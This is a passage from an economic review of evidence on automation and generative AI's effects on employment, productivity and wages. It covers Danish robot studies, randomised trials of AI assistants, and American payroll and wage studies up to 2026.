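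That difference could explain why Danish firms cut production workers and Finnish ones did not, but the two studies also cover different equipment. Humlum studied robots, while the Finnish investments included many kinds of advanced equipment, some of which does not automate work. Firms that already plan to expand may also be more likely to apply for a subsidy. And a new product can take sales from rivals just as a cheaper one can, so growth at the subsidised firms does not show that Finnish industry as a whole gained jobs.

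### Job advertisements at Chinese listed companies

Most of these studies cover robots or other machinery in Europe. Cheng (2025), in *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment*, studied digitalisation more broadly at companies listed on China's stock markets between 2016 and 2023. He scored each company by how often and how prominently its annual reports mention digital technology, and used a language model to sort its online job advertisements into five types of work.

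| Type of work | Average share of advertised jobs | Change for each extra point on the digital index |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 15.4% | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Professionals | 22.5% | +1.9 points |
| Technicians | 14.6% | +0.4 points |
| Clerical and support staff | 10.1% | −0.5 points |
| Manual workers | 37.4% | −1.9 points |

One point on the index is about one standard deviation, so the shifts are modest. They favour professionals over manual workers. The study's estimates give little support to its claim that companies also hired relatively more managers.

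Cheng also reports that digitalisation slightly reduced total hiring, but he gives no estimate of the fall, and his other results suggest that hiring rose. His scores for abstract, routine and manual work, which rise with the number of jobs a company advertises, were all higher at more digital companies.

The study mostly compares different companies, after allowing for industry, province, year and size, and is not an event study. The more digital companies may therefore have employed more professionals all along. Cheng tried to deal with this by predicting each company's digitalisation from that of other companies in the same city. The rise in professional jobs remained, but he could no longer distinguish the fall in manual jobs from zero. Annual reports are also a weak measure of technology use, because a company can write about AI without using it.

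### People never hired and effects on the whole economy

Bessen and colleagues could follow only people who already had a job at the firm. If a warehouse automates and stops replacing staff who retire, its existing workers lose nothing, but the applicants it would have hired lose out. German factories adjusted to robots largely by hiring fewer young people. Studies of firms' total employment reflect any drop in hiring, but they cannot show who would have filled those jobs or what those people earned instead.

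Event studies also miss gradual automation. Some 71 per cent of the Dutch firms never had a sudden increase in automation spending, although many of them spent steadily on it. A subscription to a generative AI tool may be too cheap to count as such an increase.

Event studies, like comparisons between regions, miss changes that affect the whole labour market. If robots lower the pay of welders throughout Denmark, comparing two Danish firms does not show it.

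Humlum built a model of the Danish economy and fitted it to the changes he observed at adopting firms. In the model, robots raised average real wages by 0.8 per cent and the pay of technical staff by 3.3 per cent, but lowered the pay of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4 per cent. That loss would have been about eight times as large if workers had not been able to change occupation. These moves account for about a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of Danish employment since 1990.

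The result depends on how easily people can change occupation, which Humlum estimated from the moves Danish workers made. In the model, young production workers can benefit from robots because they have long careers ahead in which to move into technical jobs. Older production workers bear most of the loss because their skills are worth less elsewhere and they have fewer years to make switching worthwhile.

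## Controlled experiments with generative AI: which workers gain most

Company records leave some doubt about the effects of robots, because companies choose whether to buy them. Generative AI is cheap enough for researchers to assign it to workers at random. If they give a chatbot to half of several hundred workers this way, a clear difference between the two halves' work must come from the chatbot.

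### What researchers randomise and measure

Researchers control who gets access to the tool, but some people given access don't use it, and some in the control group use another chatbot. In a trial in Argentina, 84 per cent of the people with access to an assistant used it, and an estimated 13 per cent of the others used AI anyway (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). The measured effect of access is therefore smaller than the effect of using the tool.

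Most trials measure how long a task takes and how good the result is, as judged by graders who do not know which workers had access to AI. Trials in real businesses can also count problems solved, sales or profits. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, notes that laboratory trials isolate causes better, while workplace trials better show how people behave at work.

The skill gap is the difference in performance between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. Researchers usually rank people by their work before the trial, but luck affects any ranking. Someone who scored low on the first task partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the second, with or without AI. A trial therefore has to compare how much the gap shrinks with AI and without it.

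### Weaker workers gained most in the early trials

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals with degrees, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which they could use for the second one. On that task, they finished about 11 minutes faster than the control group, which took 27 minutes, and their work averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the control group.

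ChatGPT shrank the skill gap between writers by about two-thirds. In the control group, participants whose grades differed by 2 points on the first task differed by about 0.8 points on the second, compared with about 0.3 points in the ChatGPT group. The gap narrowed largely because strong and weak writers submitted similar ChatGPT text. Most participants edited it little or not at all, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output.

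Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants with access to it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work over 40 per cent higher in quality, according to Cruces and colleagues' review of earlier trials. Consultants who had done worse beforehand improved by about 43 per cent, and those in the top half by 17 per cent.

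Gains of 43 per cent for weak consultants and 17 per cent for strong ones narrow the gap between their scores only if it was not too wide to begin with. If a weak consultant scores 4 and a strong one 6, their scores rise to 5.7 and 7.0, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.3. If the weak consultant starts at 2, the scores become 2.9 and 7.0, and the gap grows from 4 points to about 4.2. In both cases, the ratio of the strong consultant's score to the weak one's falls.

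The largest of the early studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American software company. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth had no measurable gain and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

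Only a pilot with about 50 agents was randomised. The other agents got access as training places opened up, and managers chose the order. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents who had the assistant with agents who did not yet have it, so the study resembles the event studies of robots more than a randomised experiment. To check whether managers' choices had skewed the results, they repeated the analysis using the date when an agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date, and the gains were at least as large.

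New agents without the AI assistant took eight to ten months to go from solving 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5, while new agents with it took two months. During system crashes, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they did before they had it. This suggests that they had learned from it, though crashes were rare and the estimates are noisy.

Similar patterns appear among programmers. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. A coding assistant raised the number of completed code changes by 26 per cent, and junior developers gained more. However, AI does not always help novices learn. In another trial Imas describes, 52 engineers studied an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI later scored 50 per cent on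 a test, against 67 per cent for those without. Most of the engineers who handed whole tasks to the AI scored low.

### Stronger users gained more when they had to judge the advice

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A random group got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that they could ask anything. The others got a standard business guide, which only one owner mentioned when describing changes to the business. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. In the journal version, owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while the rest may have done over 15 per cent better.

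Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, with the average owner receiving nearly two dozen suggestions. Weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which can lose money if they do not suit the business. Stronger owners picked out specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and surveys, so it is less certain than the difference in results between the two groups, which Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to test. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, instead says that weaker owners brought harder and more open-ended problems to the AI, but the published study found no such difference in their questions.

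On work beyond the AI's abilities, consultants in the trial who used AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers, as Imas reports. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without a chatbot. Neither their previous grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained. Those who gained most were good at getting useful answers out of the AI, filtering them and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. The differences shrank when participants also received diagrams of the main concepts, so better guidance can replace some of the missing skill.

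These results can be reconciled with the early trials because the tasks required different amounts of judgement. ChatGPT's first answer to a request for a press release was good enough to hand in, so the writers' own judgement hardly mattered. Kenyan shopkeepers received both helpful and harmful advice and had to tell them apart. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) accordingly recommends that firms train workers to assess AI output as well as to use AI.

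One study that people once cited as proof that AI widens gaps between workers is not reliable evidence. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists at a large company and barely helped the weakest third. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or findings.

### Trials published in 2025 and 2026

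The early trials mostly compared people in the same occupation, who tend to have similar schooling. The Argentine trial compared people with different levels of education, so it is more directly relevant to the college premium. Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to study a short report, diagnose the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

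Scores are measured in standard deviations of the less educated group's scores without AI. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 higher. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834, so the gap fell to 0.14, about a quarter of its original size. The more educated participants wrote somewhat more detailed requests and used the assistant more effectively, which may be why the gap did not close completely. An AI model graded the answers and could have favoured AI-written text, but two students who marked a tenth of them without knowing who had used the assistant gave similar scores.

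Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but still 0.20 below the more educated participants who had used it. Most of the narrowing of the education gap therefore lasted only while people had the tool.

Other recent trials are less clear about which workers gain most. Imas describes a trial with 776 Procter & Gamble employees in which AI made the ideas of technical and commercial specialists more alike. Imas also describes an evaluation at Google in which more experienced developers gained more. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI on projects they knew well, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. That trial had no novices, so it cannot show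 whether AI changed the gap between novices and experienced programmers. Coding agents have also improved a great deal since then.

Trials of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting the next step, have so far mostly measured overall performance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. For 302 of them, an agent handled standard requests (less than a tenth of all chats) while the worker supervised and could take over. These chats became shorter, but customers rated them substantially lower. Workers rescued chats well when the AI had reached a technical limit. When it handed over a customer who was already angry, they did badly, sending fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. Their other chats improved because they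 had more attention to spare.

The main results from Taobao are broken down by type of chat rather than by worker skill, so they cannot show whether AI agents narrow the skill gap. They do show that a worker's role can change from answering questions to recognising when the AI is failing, and people who were good at the first task may not be equally good at the second.

The narrowing has therefore held into late 2025 for short, well-defined tasks on which everyone has the same tool, but not for open-ended decisions. None of these trials used the models of late 2026. Better models could make workers' judgement less important, because fewer answers would be wrong, or more important, because people would hand over larger pieces of work to AI. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which the effect on inequality can change direction as AI improves.

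### Who uses AI when everyone is offered it

Differences in use were small when researchers gave people access and basic instructions. In the Argentine trial, 81 per cent of the less educated participants used the assistant, against 86 per cent of the more educated. In Noy and Zhang's trial, 80 per cent of the people with access used ChatGPT, and whether they used it was unrelated to their salary, their experience or the grade on their first task. In customer support, more experienced agents initially followed 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions and new agents 37 per cent, but the difference disappeared within five months.

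Two months after the writing trial, 42 per cent of the people randomly given ChatGPT were using it each week in their real jobs, compared with 27 per cent of the control group. Some people who do not use AI at work may therefore never have had a reason to try it.

Use is much less equal outside trials. Imas cites Danish data in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work, and users were already earning more than non-users before its release. These data are not randomised, but they matter for interpreting the trials because a tool can narrow gaps only among the people who use it.

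The Argentine figures allow a rough estimate of how unequal use of AI would affect the gap between more and less educated workers. Access raised the share of people using AI by about 70 percentage points in both groups, so the effect of using it was about 1.77 standard deviations for the less educated (1.242 ÷ 0.70) and 1.17 for the more educated (0.834 ÷ 0.71). If more educated workers were about one and a half times as likely to use AI, both groups would gain equally on average and the gap would not change. In the June 2026 survey for Groundwork Collaborative, 80 per cent of American graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with half of low-paid workers without a degree. At those rates, the gap would grow slightly, from 0.55 to 0.60 standard deviations.

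The calculation assumes that non-users would gain as much as users and counts occasional use as full use. Even so, differences in use as large as those found in surveys could cancel out the whole narrowing of the gap.

### Why a smaller gap in output may not mean a smaller gap in pay

Suppose an employer has ten novices who each earn $20 an hour and solve 2 problems an hour, and ten experienced workers who each earn $30 an hour and solve 3. Each problem costs $10 in wages for both groups. AI raises the novices' output by 35 per cent, to 2.7 problems an hour, and does not change the experienced workers' output. The table shows four ways pay and jobs could respond.

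| What happens | Novice's hourly pay | Experienced worker's hourly pay | Pay gap | Novices employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 | $30 | $10 | 10 |
| Rival employers bid up novices' pay | $27 | $30 | $3 | 10 |
| The employer values experience less | $20 | $22 | $2 | 10 |
| The employer keeps the gain | $20 | $30 | $10 | 10 |
| The employer hires fewer novices for the same workload | $20 | $30 | $10 | about 7 |

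The gap in output is the same in the last four rows. The pay gap nearly disappears in two of them, because novices gain in one and experienced workers lose in the other. In the $22 case, a novice with AI solves a problem for $7.41, and an experienced worker has to accept that rate to stay competitive.

If a new agent with AI can match one with more than six months' experience, employers have a reason to value experience less. In Autor and Thompson's expertise model, automating the expert part of a job raises employment in it and can lower its pay. Noy and Zhang make a similar argument about programming. If people working with AI must be able to check its code, expert programmers remain scarce and their pay could rise. But if basic knowledge is enough, many more people could do the work, and wages could fall even as productivity rises.

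Hiring fewer novices would not change the wages of those in work. Payroll records since 2022 show fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI. An employer with growing demand might instead hire more novices, since they now cost less per problem solved.

Which workers gain also depends on how employers set pay. In the customer support study, bonuses for meeting targets made up an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's earnings. A novice who solves more problems could earn a larger bonus, but only until the company raises the target. A top agent whose output had not changed might then miss it, even though the AI had learned from the best agents' chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell whether anyone's earnings rose or fell.

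At Taobao, the company paid workers for each standard chat whether they or the AI handled it, so workers who supervised the AI shared in the saving. A company could later cut that rate. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues ranked participants, for fairness, only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. They paid the top third of each group 25,000 pesos (about $18), the middle third half of that and the bottom third nothing. AI raised scores a great deal, but under this payment rule it could not change any group's average pay.

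The trials also cover only a few occupations, and most lasted between minutes and months. Most measure differences between people doing the same work, whereas much of the rise in inequality since 1980 has been between groups of workers, firms and industries. If AI makes customer support cheaper, some agents may have to find other jobs, and software companies may hire more engineers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such shifts between occupations could benefit higher-skilled workers, even though the least skilled agents gained most within the job they studied.

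## Jobs and pay since 2022: the evidence on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and employers chose whether to use it. Researchers therefore cannot compare randomly chosen groups, as they did in the trials. They compare occupations, firms or age groups in the years around that date and try to rule out other explanations, including the sharp rise in interest rates from March 2022, the slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom, and the spread of remote work.

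### The American payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. They followed the firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared each fifth's headcount with its level in November 2022.

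The study found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment in its sample grew by about 6 per cent to June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed jobs than in other jobs.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of the age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 57% | −11% |
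| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% |
| All occupations | 100% | −2% |

For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones, there would have been 110. Employment was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure.

The figure of a fifth measures how far young people's employment in exposed jobs fell relative to other jobs, so it is not the share of these workers whom AI put out of a job. Suppose 100 young people would have taken exposed jobs and 100 would have taken other jobs, but five switch from exposed jobs to the others. The counts become 95 and 105, a gap of about 10 per cent with nobody out of work. In the payroll data, the fall in exposed jobs reduced young people's total employment by about 6 points and growth in other jobs added back about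 4, so the total fell by only 2 per cent.

Older workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs, much as it did in the rest.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed across the American labour market. Young workers in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave them, by at least as much as their peers in other jobs. Mass dismissals would have made departures rise. German factories adjusted to robots in a similar way.

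Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's logs of Claude conversations, which classify each use as replacing a person's work (doing a task for them) or complementing it (helping them do it). For each occupation, they estimated together the effects of the share of Claude use that replaces work, the share that complements it, and overall Claude use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in the replacing share, and neither of the other measures had a clear effect. The loss shrank steadily with age, to under 1 per cent for those over 50. Complementary use went with an employment gain of about 2 per cent for workers in their forties.

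One possible reason is that young workers mostly bring knowledge from courses and textbooks, which language models have also learned, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, documented knowledge, but this link disappears among occupations with similar shares of graduates. The link between hands-on knowledge and job growth for older workers remains in the same comparison.

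Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most in the states with the highest use of Claude, by about 19 per cent. By region, it fell by 21 per cent in the West, 13 per cent in the Northeast, 9 per cent in the Midwest and 7 per cent in the South. The West also has most of the big technology companies, so a technology slump could explain this pattern nearly as well as AI. Employment fell more among young women than young men, because more young women work in the exposed occupations that shrank.

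### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Several of the strongest objections come from their own checks.

Part of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Office work held up well in the first months of the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed fifth, was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, bringing relative employment back near its old level around November 2022, and the other 17 came later. A return to normal would have ended in 2022, but a slower change that began before ChatGPT, such as remote work or disrupted schooling, could have continued.

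Of the controls, education reduces the estimated gap most. More exposed occupations employ more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35 per cent graduates. With no controls, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell about 18 points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall was 9 points and only marginally significant. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the same comparison reduced the shortfall from 19 points to 6, which could not be distinguished from zero.

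Whether the control is appropriate depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, or demand for them fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, the smaller number is closer to the effect of AI. If AI hurts graduates because it can do what universities teach, the control removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. There is some evidence for each view. Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, those exposed to AI still lost young workers, up to about age 30, which damage to university courses cannot explain. Where over 70 per cent have a degree, employment of young people fell overall and exposure made little difference.

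Rising interest rates are a popular alternative explanation to AI. Brookings notes critics' point that job advertisements started falling before ChatGPT and that the timing fits the rise in rates better. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the 18-point estimate barely changed. Rate-sensitive occupations such as construction tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates ought to have hurt the comparison group more. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software firms and consultancies.

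Studies disagree on how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the link weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found a link with AI. It also held when they left out technology firms, computer occupations and jobs that people cannot do from home. The two teams defined "junior" differently and used different data (Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and job advertisements), so neither result refutes the other.

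The gap is much larger in ADP's payroll records than in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 the most exposed fifth fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the payroll data, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In professional, information and financial services the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The difference is in education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a shortfall of 7 points and the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster. Part of this difference comes from a 2024 revision of the survey's population weights. Another part may reflect a real difference in the employers covered. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and the sample leaves out firms founded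 after it began, so young people who found work at small or new firms would be missing from the payroll data.

Changes in method have also made the study's trend look steeper than it is. *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, by Thompson, reported a 13 per cent decline when the first version appeared. The November 2025 version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), gave 16 per cent, and the latest gives 19. But the first two figures compared jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of any slump that hits a whole firm, while the 19 per cent comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment. Measured without the adjustment throughout, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. In a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the within-firm estimates still point the same way but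 have become more sensitive to technical choices. That weakens the best evidence against the view that exposed young people simply worked at struggling firms.

### Evidence from other data

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used American government administrative data, which aren't limited to ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the raw patterns by age and by industry's AI exposure were similar to those in the payroll study. Tucker also found that fewer young people were entering entry-level jobs and that interest rates explained little of the decline. Some of the divergence again predates ChatGPT. The direction of the payroll result therefore holds in better data, though its size is less certain.

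Exposure measures do not identify which employers use AI, so some researchers identify adopters directly. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, again because of reduced hiring, while senior employment kept growing. But firms recruiting AI specialists in 2023 were probably technology-minded firms that had hired heavily in 2021, and such firms had other reasons to stop taking on juniors.

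*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) compared British firms by how exposed their workforces were to generative AI. The more exposed firms cut employment by about 4.5 per cent relative to the others, and junior positions by about 5.8 per cent. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes the hiring effects in the two countries as similar.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in AI, found only a small and insignificant gap in unemployment between workers in exposed and unexposed occupations. According to a summary by the business blog Digital Applied (2026), the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by 14 per cent, but the result was only marginally significant.

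Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June to August 2026 because new graduates are looking for work then and 2026 may be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to have an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who want a job but are not looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not reveal a jump. They found some sign that unemployment rose with the availability of remote work.

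Hiring can fall while unemployment stays steady. A graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant, perhaps for much less pay, counts as employed in the household survey Fairlie and Wu used but still contributes to the 19 per cent gap. The survey is also small, so it could easily miss a loss concentrated in a few occupations.

The Danish evidence casts the most doubt on large effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time. Yet neither earnings nor hours changed in any of the 11 occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 1 per cent. The study is a much more direct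 test than comparing exposure scores because it recorded who used a chatbot and which employers encouraged it. But the survey covers people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses are among people whom firms did not hire. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use at work.

### Where the reports of slower pay came from

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that AI was holding back American wages even though it was not destroying jobs. Fortune (2026) wrote on 8 September that the squeeze was worst for the lowest-paid workers in the most exposed jobs. On 14 September, TechRadar published Hale (2026), *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth*. The same day, 凤凰网 (2026) relayed a CNBC report in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* ("AI hasn't taken your job yet, but it is already hitting your wallet"). It named the report's source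 as *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper published in July by the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

Edlich and Slok took official wage estimates for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that appear in Claude's logs, counting a score of 0.5 or more as high exposure. Relative to other occupations, real wages in high-exposure occupations were about 6.7 per cent lower after 2023 than before. The shortfall was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and indistinguishable from zero in the highest-paid quarter. They concluded that firms were taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

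The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, as Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) pointed out. That is an average of fewer than three in each of the four pay groups, so one unusual occupation could produce the result for the lowest-paid. The largest estimate, a 24.3 per cent shortfall for service workers, is based on 239 yearly observations, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about it.

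The paper's claim that employment did not change is also weaker than it sounds. It estimates that employment fell by about 6 per cent, almost as much as wages, but the true figure could lie anywhere between a fall of 21 per cent and a rise of 11 per cent. The paper therefore cannot show that pay adjusted while employment did not.

The 6.7 per cent may also partly reflect an earlier trend, because it compares average relative pay in 2023–2025 with the average for 2015–2022. The midpoints of these periods are five and a half years apart, so if relative pay in the 11 occupations had fallen by 1 per cent a year since 2015, the averages would differ by about 5.5 per cent without any effect from AI. The official wage estimates also lag, because each year's figures pool survey rounds from three years. Most of the rounds behind the 2023 figures took place before ChatGPT was released.

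The paper is also unclear about what its main figure, 6.7 per cent, compares. The text describes two groups of occupations, but the equation seems to use the exposure score itself. If so, the figure is the predicted gap between a job with none of its tasks in the logs and a job with all of them, although no occupation in the sample scores above 0.745.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute raised a further objection in the report that 凤凰网 relayed. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies may spend the savings elsewhere and raise pay in other jobs, so part of the gap would come from gains by less exposed workers. Axios gives a likely example, in which the data centre building boom may be raising pay in the construction trades. Edlich and Slok nevertheless convert the gap into an income loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, which assumes that exposed workers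 would have kept pace with less exposed workers without AI.

### Why studies of pay disagree

A stronger study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), also finds slower pay growth in exposed jobs. It compares occupations within the same industry or firm, covers only office-based industries such as finance, software and professional services, and controls for remote work. The table shows its results alongside the others. The gap reported for this study is between occupations near the top of the exposure scale (the 90th percentile) and near the bottom (the 10th).

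| Study | Measure of pay | Pay in more exposed jobs, relative to less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base salary in payroll records, to June 2026 | Little difference |
| Edlich and Slok | Average annual wage by occupation, to 2025 | −6.7% |
| Azar and colleagues | Median hourly wage by occupation and industry, to 2025 | −4.9% |
| Azar and colleagues | Pay in job advertisements, to 2026 | −8.7% |
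| Azar and colleagues | Estimated pay of people starting new jobs, to 2026 | −10.8% |

By 2026 the loss in pay was about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in mid-level ones, with no measurable loss in senior ones. Workers over 40 in junior positions also lost pay, so on this evidence the effect on pay depends on seniority rather than age. The payroll study, by contrast, found job losses concentrated among the young.

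Azar and colleagues also offer an explanation for how pay can weaken without layoffs. In highly exposed occupations, moves directly from one employer to another fell by 2.8 percentage points a year, more than a quarter of their earlier rate, while moves out of work did not change. Workers also became less likely to leave a low-paying employer for a better one. Employers therefore have more power over pay, the reverse of what happened in the tight labour market of 2021 and 2022. Phil Camporeale of JPMorgan told Axios that workers in exposed sectors had become more anxious to keep their jobs and were asking for less.

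Several differences could explain why the payroll study finds so little. Its main measure is base salary, which leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and shares. Employers can cut these without changing base salaries, and they make up the largest part of pay in the well-paid exposed occupations. The payroll study also compares jobs across the whole economy, while Azar and colleagues compare jobs within office industries.

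A change in who holds the jobs can also hide a fall in pay. Suppose an office has two juniors on $25 an hour and eight seniors on $50, an average of $45. If one junior leaves and is not replaced, the average rises by about 5 per cent to $47.22, although nobody's pay has changed. If everyone's pay then fell by 5 per cent, the average would return to about $45, almost no change overall. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed people who stayed with one employer. Real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at every age, though the differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

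Their result for new hires is harder to reconcile with that of Azar and colleagues. In the payroll records, real starting pay for young people shows no obvious link with exposure, and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These records contain what employers actually paid, whereas the starting pay that Azar and colleagues use is partly estimated by the data company Revelio from advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey. Azar and colleagues also use advertised wages, which are real offers, but many employers do not publish any. The payroll evidence on starting salaries is therefore more direct, but Azar and colleagues have the better comparison of similar jobs.

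In February 2026 the Dallas Fed, the regional central bank for Texas, found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022 across 205 occupations. But the Dallas Express reports that a relationship appeared when Dallas Fed economist Davis separated occupations by how much experience adds to pay. Among occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners, wage growth was weaker in those more exposed to AI. Davis concluded that the reward for experience was rising in exposed occupations. An average across all occupations can therefore show no effect while the pay of beginners and experienced workers diverges.

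This resembles Autor and Thompson's theory that pay depends on whether a machine takes over the expert or the easy part of a job. Autor made the same point about the Apollo study in September, according to 凤凰网, arguing that exposure alone cannot predict how wages will change. In the same report, Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly changed the pay of any industry or group, though he thought the evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs was growing. He expected that in America, where job turnover is high and the social safety net is thin, the damage might eventually appear more in wages than in employment.

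### Software, customer service, finance, health care and construction

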